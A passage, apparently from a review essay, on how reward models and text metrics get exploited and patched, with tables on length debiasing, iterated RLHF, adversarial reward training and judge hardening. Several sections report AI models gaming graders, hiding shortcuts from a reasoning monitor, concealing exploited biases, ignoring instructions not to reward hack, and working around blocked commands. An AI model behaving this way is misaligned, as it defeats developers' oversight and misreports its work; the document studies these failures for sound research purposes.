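| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full projection doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. In those models, the confidence direction evidently contained useful information about whether the answer was right. A developer would have to use known correct answers to tune α separately for each reward model.

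Fein and colleagues could not fix sycophancy with linear projection. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused some other loss. The team also classifies sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as too complex for a linear fix. These exceptions are important because OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update over excessive agreement.

### Testing two patches on selected responses

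Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and Lamparth and colleagues' paper tests the projection method with best-of-64 selection. It also tests a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. That method fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all the responses to all the prompts, then subtracts that curve from the scores.

On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the curve reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation went from 0.065 to −0.138, so a slight tendency to score longer responses higher became a stronger tendency to score shorter ones higher. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all five corrected reward models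 tended to score longer responses higher.

Lamparth and colleagues then compared the responses each patched reward model selected with those the original selected. For AlpacaEval, the table gives the percentage of comparisons the patched version won, according to an AI judge whose verdicts are adjusted for length. For GSM8K, it gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, projection | AlpacaEval, curve | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, projection | GSM8K, curve |
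|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 46.2 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 51.7 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Projection improved the AlpacaEval selections for four of the five reward models, but only DeBERTa gained more than two points. DeBERTa also accounts for all of the average improvement on GSM8K. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, projection brought the length correlation within prompts closer to zero, but the selected responses were clearly worse. The test measured no other features, so it is unclear whether projection overcorrected or the exploit moved to another feature.

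The curve had smaller effects on AlpacaEval, with significant losses for two reward models and gains for two others. It also lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score on GSM8K by 3.6 points. Lamparth and colleagues tried only one correction strength, and a weaker one might have avoided some of these losses.

### When the subtraction goes too far

Overcorrection can occur because the developer subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help, or because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case any subtraction does harm. To distinguish these cases, Lamparth and colleagues propose repeating the optimisation with different fractions of the correction. If some fraction improves quality, the original patch was merely too strong.

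To remove length bias, Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced a preference dataset so that longer responses no longer won more often. The reward model's accuracy on the WebGPT dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either length had accounted for most of what the model had learned, or the balancing also removed other useful information.

Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a reward model balanced in this way. The policy wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. A GPT-4o judge preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons with the unpatched policy, and preferred the unpatched policy's answers in 45%. They then built a reward model that separates length from quality but adds some of the length score back, depending on the prompt. The policy trained against it wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the unpatched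 one, and won 37% of comparisons to the other's 28%. CIDEr-R had taken a similar approach by making the length penalty relative to the reference.

### Evidence that debiasing can improve quality

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in reward models or preference training. The published results were not enough to certify that any of them had removed an exploit without moving it elsewhere. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, although for two of these, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 test. Thirteen were not separately tested for their effect on the quality of a policy's outputs. The other twelve reportedly improved outputs, but their evaluations did not track the other features that the theorem requires.

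Some of the improvements were large. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) trained a small second network alongside the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discarded it before training the policy. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. Two AI judges also favored the new policy. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added artificial preference pairs to the reward model's training data to separate length from content. Their policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its output also became shorter.

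Huang and colleagues' curve did better in their own experiments than in the best-of-64 test. They used the corrected scores to choose training examples for four language models. The models' length-adjusted win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with the uncorrected scores.

These studies judged the output of optimised policies, so subtracting a length bias probably does often improve answers overall, even if another exploit grows. However, most of the studies relied on AI judges, and several tested only one starting model. People preferring the new answers would not rule out a shift towards confidence either, because people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

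*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into a length score and a quality score and keeps only the second. Results for this method have been less consistent. The paper reported better answers than ordinary training produced at the same length, but Bu and colleagues later found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses, and Kim and colleagues' version did worse than ordinary training. The later tests used different data and training conditions, and one may have been a failed run.

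### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also hide the signs of a fault while the fault gets worse. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to pass an automatic check without doing the task. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

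Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

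The policy could lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and it learned to write less. A developer who counted only references to shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model in that run discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the drop in references. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

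## Retraining the scorer on what the policy now writes

BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE are fixed formulas, so researchers could patch them only by rewriting them. Developers of a reward model can also collect what the optimised policy writes, ask people to label it, retrain the reward model on the labels, and then optimise the policy again. This method uses errors that optimisation has produced, whereas Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on errors they had planted themselves.

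In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns from the initial policy's responses, few of which are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the model's scores can therefore stop matching human preferences as the policy reaches higher rewards. Labeling the policy's current responses supplies the missing data.

### One round of retraining

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
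2. Labellers pick the better response in each pair.
3. Developers add the new pairs to the old ones and train a new reward model.
4. They optimise a policy against the new reward model and give its output to a held-out judge.
5. That policy writes the responses for the next round.

Suppose the old reward model scores a confident but empty answer 4 points above a careful one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives the empty answer a 98% chance of winning. If labellers choose the careful answer, training corrects the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave the labellers' choice. Here 1 − P is 0.98, compared with 0.018 for a pair the model already ranks correctly by 4 points. About 200 pairs of the first kind therefore carry as much weight in training as 10,000 of the second, so a small amount of new data can change the scores considerably.

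Retraining the scorer on comparisons of the policy's new responses corrects an exploit only if the two responses in a pair differ in how much they use it. Once a policy writes confident, empty answers every time, both responses have the same fault, and the scorer can't learn to penalise it from the labellers' choice. Developers need to collect the pairs before the policy reaches that point, or compare its new responses with older ones.

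The loop can also teach a reward model a new bias, because the policy writes the texts that people compare. If its better answers happen to share some harmless habit, the next reward model may learn to reward the habit. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model that, in 76.9% of 1,000 pairs of similar responses, gave the higher score to the one containing the keyword "AI". Four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the response without the keyword, so the preference probably came from how the first model was trained.

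### Adversarial reward learning

Researchers tried a version of this method on storytelling before it became common for chatbots. After training on METEOR and ROUGE-L had produced nonsense, Wang and colleagues replaced those metrics with a neural network that they kept training alongside the policy. The network took one part of a story, usually a sentence, and the matching photograph as input and returned a score.

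Training alternated between two kinds of update. A reward update raised the scores of human stories and lowered the scores of stories that the policy had just written. A policy update then used policy gradient training, with this quantity as the reward for a story W:

R(W) − log π(W)

R is the learned score and π(W) is the probability that the policy assigns to the story. The second term favours less probable stories, which discourages the policy from writing the same one every time.

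Nobody had to label the stories, because the method treats every human-written story as good and every machine-written story as bad. If the policy started to end each story with "We had a great time", that sentence would become a sign of machine writing, and the next reward update would lower its score, whereas a fixed metric would have kept rewarding it.

Scores on the older metrics hardly differed from those under conventional training. BLEU-4 rose from 13.7 to 14.1 and CIDEr from 8.7 to 9.4, while ROUGE-L fell from 29.7 to 29.5. Crowd workers noticed a much larger difference. They took the machine's story for the human one 38.4% of the time, up from 22.4% for conventional training. When they compared the two systems directly, they preferred the new one for relevance by 61.7% to 25.1%, and for expressiveness, which included grammar and lack of repetition, by 66.1% to 18.8%.

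An ordinary generative adversarial network reached 34.3% in the first test. It also trains a scorer to tell human text from machine text, but with a different objective, so most of the improvement seems to come from continually retraining the scorer rather than from the choice of objective.

The scorer receives everything the policy writes, so in principle it can detect any exploit that sets machine stories apart from human ones, but some distortions survived. Men appeared about twice as often as women in the human training stories, but 3.4 times as often in the machine's. Parties outnumbered weddings by 2.8 to 1 in the training stories and by 4.8 to 1 in the output. An ideal scorer would have corrected this, because the excess of parties distinguished the machine's stories from human ones. The method also rewards resemblance to human writing, so it can penalise a good story that no person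 would have written.

### New human labels in every round

Chatbot developers want answers that people prefer, which may not resemble any existing text, so they pay for new comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a procedure called iterated online RLHF, in which Anthropic regularly retrained its preference models (its term for reward models) on responses from its latest assistants. The new data contained many more high-quality responses than the earlier data.

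Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained on a static dataset. The researchers also turned the workers' choices into Elo scores, which rate competitors by their wins and losses. These scores rose during training but did not match the preference models' predictions. Retraining produced better assistants but did not make the preference models' scores reliable for the newest one.

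Meta trained successive reward models in a similar way for Llama 2, released in 2023. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits both projects with showing that the iterative method significantly improves performance, but notes that outsiders cannot fully access their data or training details. Although the newer assistants were preferred overall, some exploits could also have survived or appeared along the way.

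### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the loop under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a small reward model on those labels and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

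In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy moved far enough from its starting point, and it fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL values if each round started from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four with every method the researchers tried.

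Three choices affected the outcome:

| Choice | Most robust option | Results of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Pool the data from all rounds | Using only the latest data, or a sample of constant size, helped less |
| Reward model | Train one new model on the pooled data | Combining models from earlier rounds helped little at 70 million parameters, but more at 160 million |
| Starting policy | Return to the original policy each round | Continuing from the last policy often preserved the damage |

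Pooling has the advantage of providing four times as much data by the fourth round. But the reward models trained on only the latest data also did much better than the first one, with no more data than it had. Labels on the optimised policy's output are therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's output.

Retraining the reward model did not fix a policy that was already badly overoptimised. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies worked better, but the worst cases still did not recover.

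Any exploit that the gold model recognises lowers the gold score, even if nobody has named it, so the score's rise shows that the total damage decreased. Some damage remained. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores instead of the average and found that the reward model and the gold model diverged again at high KL in every round. Retraining extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but a policy could still leave that range. Like the other experiments with gold models, this one cannot detect labelling errors, and new labels from the same kind of labeller will repeat them.

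### Training a policy to find exploits

With the ordinary loop, developers learn of an exploit only after a policy has adopted it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for exploits earlier by training a separate policy to fool the reward model. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above the typical score for that prompt

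R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is a second reward model, and λ is greater than 1. The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first. The adversarial policy does best with text that R₁ scores well and R₂ scores very badly.

The researchers paired about 1,000 of these texts with ordinary responses, automatically labelled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs together. They could skip human labelling because the attacks were so reliable. Human judges confirmed that between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models had succeeded. The models' faults included giving high scores to text without punctuation and to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

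After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a different attack might have succeeded. Ordinary policies were a better test, since nobody had trained them to fool the reward model in this way. In the experiments with real preference data, a policy trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the conventional model. The retraining therefore also helped against exploits that ordinary optimisation finds. In a simulated setting, however, it only slightly raised the best quality a policy reached, so its main benefit was to delay the decline.

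Bukharin and colleagues also found that attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so developers have to repeat the search for each new model. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse, probably because the examples were too alike. The search also misses any fault that R₁ and R₂ share. With two rounds, the procedure needed three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

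In their experiments, disagreement between the two reward models was a strong sign of poor quality among the adversarial policy's responses, with a correlation of −0.70. Among ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05. Penalising disagreement in an ensemble will therefore add mostly noise until the policy has moved a long way from normal text.

### Testing on faults left out of the training data

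Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested whether retraining on some faults reduces others. They used the reward model to steer a text generator towards good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high. To find the good responses, they took a policy that normally writes good responses, considered only its most probable next words at each step, and favoured those that lowered the reward. To find the bad ones, they trained a policy on reversed preferences and favoured words that raised the reward.

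They applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, kept the variants it ranked wrongly, and retrained it with the correct labels. Including good responses that score too low guards against overcorrection, because the reward model also learns what not to penalise.

The test used four other changes to responses: padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspelled harmful words. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy under these changes than conventional ones, and they remained as accurate on unaltered text. This is direct evidence that retraining helped beyond the training examples. However, a language model was instructed to write the altered responses, and a policy under optimisation could find stranger ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) shows that a top-ranked reward model can still score gibberish above good answers.

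### Using a language model to search for biases

A thousand adversarial texts do not tell a developer what the reward model has got wrong. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for faults that they could describe in a sentence. A language model looked at sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature A counted as a bias if two conditions held:

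- Adding A raised the reward on average.
- An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with A less than half the time.

The search kept the most promising candidates, generated variations on them and repeated the process. In this way it found that Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, rewards redundant spaces. One sampled response to a question about politics contained a typo, which led to the hypothesis that the reward model favours spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes turned out to lower the reward, and repeated words lowered it more. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the reward by an average of 0.91 points. Triple spaces, tried next, raised it by 0.41, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

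The researchers also found a more serious fault through the search. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

Many of the biases depend on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to lists in how-to guides but not in general, and the spacing bias appeared for many conversational topics but not for all. A developer who tested one broad set of prompts could easily miss them. The search covered 20 topics and can find only faults that a language model proposes and the judge recognises.

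Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy concentrated on finding biases, but the rewritten pairs can also be used to train a repaired reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) retrained reward models on such pairs to reduce three known biases at once. The table shows how often the reward models favoured the response with more of each feature.

| Feature | Before retraining | After retraining | Human raters |
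|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | 61% | 38.5% | – |

Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. The preference for jargon came close to the human level, but about half of the excess preference for length remained. These figures cover only the features in the retraining data, so another bias could have grown without affecting them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses an automatic search to guide repairs. It keeps a candidate feature only if the reward model ranked the original pair differently from human raters and editing the feature in both directions changed the score as predicted.

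### Judges that accept empty answers

Developers also use language models as judges to check answers to maths and science questions against a reference solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a fault in these judges that they found when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few generic opening words. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, accepted about 90% of these replies. Further tests showed that many judges, including leading commercial models, sometimes accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer.

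To repair a judge, the researchers took 20,000 questions, had another model write solutions and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They made sure that none of the ten strings they planned to test was in the data. The table shows results on five sets of questions for three judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

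| Training as a judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 opening sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The retrained judge rejected nearly all the strings it had never seen, including punctuation marks, which look nothing like the added sentences. But ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the fault, and the added examples mainly improved the worst cases. There was little sign that the judge overcorrected. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 with the added examples and 0.91 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement.

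Those tests used a fixed list of strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) hardened a judge in a similar way and then trained policies against it. The average number of wrong answers that the judge accepted during training fell from 655 to 42. The examples from the hardened judge were coherent but incorrect mathematics instead of gibberish or blank replies, which makes them harder for a person to spot.

### Amending the judge's instructions

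Changing a judge's written instructions takes less work than retraining it. Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference solution. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, this cut the acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems. On general reasoning questions, where judges often need the question to grade the answer, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking judges to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote, reduced the larger judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

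For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and amend it when they see an exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) examined suspiciously high-scoring responses from early training runs. They found habits such as flattering the user and praising their own answer, and added a rubric against these to later runs. They reported that training became more stable.

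Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes similar rules, which forbid opening compliments and statements about why the answer is good. The company acknowledged that its rubric may favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous, partly because it discourages hedging. Lamparth and colleagues' chatbot moved in the same direction after they penalised length. Each rule in a rubric covers one habit, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce exploits that nobody has described.

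### Policies that generalise from one exploit to another

Retraining works best if a policy's exploits are separate habits, each of which disappears when it stops earning a reward. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) showed that a policy can learn something more general. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on artificial documents, including news reports and research abstracts, that described all 52 errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They removed examples in which any of the other five could apply.

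Reading the documents alone had little effect. But after the model learned to exploit the 47 errors, it also exploited the five held-out ones more often, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It also adopted new ones. When the prompt contained a news article about a supposed preference for code blocks, the model added an unnecessary code block to its answer to an unrelated question.

The researchers designed the training to produce this behaviour, and the documents described each error explicitly. Ordinary policies get less direct information, though published lists of real reward-model biases may end up in their training data. The experiment shows that generalisation is possible, but not how often it happens in normal training.

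*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The policy again exploited the five held-out errors. A policy trained only to imitate high-reward responses did not generalise in this way.

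This gives developers who retrain a reward model another reason to restart from the original policy in each round, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. A policy that has learned to do whatever it believes reward models favour could start exploiting the remaining errors as soon as a patch removes the ones it was using. Asking the policy about its behaviour may not reveal this. One of the 47 errors was that reward models supposedly penalise any admission of such faults, and Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal what it was doing.

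## Where reward models differ from text metrics

The language model that Marks and colleagues trained could exploit errors it had only read about, which no captioning system in 2017 could have done. Differences like this limit how much the history of text metrics can predict about reward models. Some of these differences suggest that reward models will be harder to repair than metrics were, and others suggest that they will be easier.

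### Scoring without a reference

A text metric compares the policy's output with a reference that the policy didn't write. If the comparison works, text that drifts away from the reference scores lower, however fluent or flattering it is. A reward model has only the prompt and the response, so nothing corrects its score for a kind of text that it learned to overrate. The KL penalty partly substitutes for a reference, but it keeps the policy close to an earlier model rather than to a good answer. In this respect, the history of text metrics is probably too optimistic a guide to repairing reward models.

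A reference doesn't help if the metric compares text with it badly, as when BLEURT gave the German hotel review 0.90 against the reference "a". But even a crude comparison can work if the references are good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as a reward for training chatbots, after first testing it on 889 prompts for which users had compared two chatbots' answers. With five references per prompt, written by strong language models, BLEU picked the answer the user preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two leading reward models. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time.

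The researchers then trained three small language models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or the smaller of the two reward models. About half of the references for this stage came from people and the rest from language models. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
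| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on all three. The random reward shows that the training procedure alone did not produce the gains. Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. In an automatic check, the BLEU-trained model's answers scored as more factual on two of three question sets and about equally factual on the third.

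In these results, BLEU, a formula from 2002, nearly matched a modern reward model, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress from crude scores to learned ones. But much of BLEU's success came from the references, since training the two Qwen models simply to imitate them worked as well or better. When Chang and colleagues used references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to be very long, the larger Qwen model scored 34.6, almost the same as before training. BLEU also agreed poorly with users on maths, where correct answers can look very different from one another. A lab training the strongest model available also has no better model to write its references.

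The evidence that BLEU resisted exploitation is weak too. The two human judges were co-authors, ties counted in BLEU's favour, and training made only one pass through the prompts. Chang and colleagues did not test longer optimisation. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. After training on the reward model, it began 70.6% with "Sure!". The researchers suggest that GRPO amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had.

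### Public formulas and private networks

BLEU has been public since 2002, so anyone with a computer could look for its faults. Callison-Burch and colleagues, for example, counted the ways to scramble a sentence without lowering its score. But the stability that made BLEU and CIDEr-D useful for comparing systems also discouraged repairs. Captioning researchers who added the end marker to CIDEr-D scored about two points lower than rivals who left it out.

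A company that trains its own reward model can retrain or replace it whenever it finds a fault, without making published results incomparable. OpenAI, for example, removed the reward that favoured goblins. Being able to make such changes is an advantage over text metrics, which stayed in use for years after their faults were known.

However, outsiders cannot test a private reward model. ChatGPT users could notice the model's odd manner, but they could not run the "Nerdy" reward on sample texts to find the cause. Findings about one reward model may also not apply to another. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one rarely worked on another, whereas the scrambled sentences from 2006 still fool BLEU.

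### Policies that recognise a grader

The captioning systems that learned to end with "with a" were small networks that found the phrase by sampling. Current models can work out how a grader operates and plan around it. Rogero (2026) collects examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One OpenAI model wrote in its reasoning during training, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told the model o3 what users wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

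Instructions do little to prevent this. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, a model gamed the task in 80% of attempts. The rate was 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

A policy that searches for exploits should find one sooner after each patch than a policy that samples at random, so new exploits may appear faster in reward models than the history of text metrics suggests. The evidence on whether more capable models game tests more often is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. The evidence that exploits have become more elaborate is more consistent.

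A crude score can also be safer to optimize when the policy is already capable. The 2018 storytelling network learned almost nothing from BLEU because long matches were too rare. Chang and colleagues started with models that already wrote fluent answers, so matches were common enough to guide training, and nonsense was far from the models' usual output.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers no longer need a score that imitates human taste. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on new code. These checks don't reward long answers or confident wording, which removes many of the recorded exploits. But reward models still have to score essays, advice and conversation.

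A checker also can't detect flaws it doesn't test for. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, note that a correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it and invented the reasoning. With code tests, a model may also be able to find the answers or alter the tests. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

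Models have also tried to get around patches to these tests. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities its models had been exploiting in an internal software system. Within days, according to Rogero, the models found a new way to use the same system to pass messages. Both patches changed the environment rather than the score, but the models still tried other exploits. Even so, most of the studies Rogero reviews report that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. Developers can also often establish that a model copied a solution or altered a test, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is too flattering.

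### When a score leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when a score covers only some of the qualities people value. The world in the model has L such qualities. More of each is better, but they all draw on a limited resource, such as space on a page or a reader's attention. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only J of these qualities, where J < L.

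Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible level. This is because the machine can lower any omitted quality that is still above its minimum and use the freed resource for something the proxy rewards. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising the proxy must eventually do more harm than good, however small the omission. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall low enough.

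An example with invented numbers shows what the theory predicts for adding one more term to the score. Suppose an answer has four qualities, its true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Each quality starts at 4, so the answer is worth 16. The policy then maximises the sum of whichever qualities the score includes.

| Qualities in the score | Final level of each | True value if the others can fall to 0 | True value if the others can fall to −5 |
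|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

(The last column assumes that lowering a quality below 0 frees a negligible amount of the resource.)

Every added term helps in this example, and when the floor is 0, the third term turns a loss into a gain. When the floor is −5, the answer still ends up worse than it started, even with three of the four qualities in the score. The theory therefore allows that adding terms can help, but it predicts that the remaining damage will appear in whatever the score still omits, and that its size will depend on how bad the omitted quality can get. For example, a dull style does limited harm, but the harm from a false statement about a drug dose may have no such limit.

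Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation can keep helping if the developer updates the proxy repeatedly. They define the sensitivity of a quality as the value gained from a small increase divided by the resource it uses. Each step is an improvement if the proxy always contains the J qualities with the highest sensitivity and the developer updates it before the world has changed much. This holds until the highest sensitivity among the omitted qualities equals the lowest among those in the proxy. In the example, a quality at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so including it becomes more worthwhile as it declines. Updating the proxy repeatedly resembles what labs do when they retrain a scorer between rounds of optimisation.

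The result holds only if the developer knows how much each omitted quality currently matters, which a flawed score does not show. It also requires that the machine never lower an omitted quality for no gain. Without that second condition, the only guaranteed way to avoid harm is to switch the machine off at once.

Several of the theory's other assumptions may fail for text:

- Qualities don't always compete. When Yan and colleagues trained a translation system on BLEURT and COMET together, both neural and word-matching metrics held steady or improved.
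- Training usually stops long before the score reaches its maximum, and a KL penalty can keep it from getting there. The theorems describe the end of the process.
- A score can protect a quality it doesn't mention. BLEU has no term for factual accuracy, but matching accurate references made the Qwen model's answers more factual.
- The proxy in the theory measures its own qualities correctly. BLEURT was supposed to measure similarity of meaning and gave the hotel review a high score anyway, which is an error of measurement and not an omission.

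The last point matters most for patches, because a developer who adds a missing term also adds that term's errors. The theory does well at explaining invented objects in captions, which CIDEr-D could not check for, but it explains much less about text that a learned scorer misjudges.

### Yearly tests of translation metrics

Translation researchers have a regular public test of their metrics against new human ratings, which reward-model developers largely lack. Every year, the WMT conference collects new texts, has current systems translate them and asks people to rate the results. Metric developers submit scores for the same translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics and AI judges in 16 language pairs.

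The test has several safeguards. Outside teams contribute challenge sets designed to expose weaknesses, such as a tendency to reward fluent but irrelevant text. The organisers also include decoy metrics that lack essential information, such as one that is not given the translation. If a decoy scored well, the test would be too easy. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) computed its public leaderboard from a simple baseline's annotations instead of the human ones, so participants could not use it to tune their entries to the human annotations.

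In the 2025 results, the metrics did not rank in their usual order. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The middle column shows how often a scorer ranked two translations of the same passage in the same order as people did. The other two columns measure how well the scorer agreed with people about which systems are better, first for all systems and then without those that had probably been tuned to metrics.

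| Scorer | Systems, all | Translations of one passage | Systems, without tuned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
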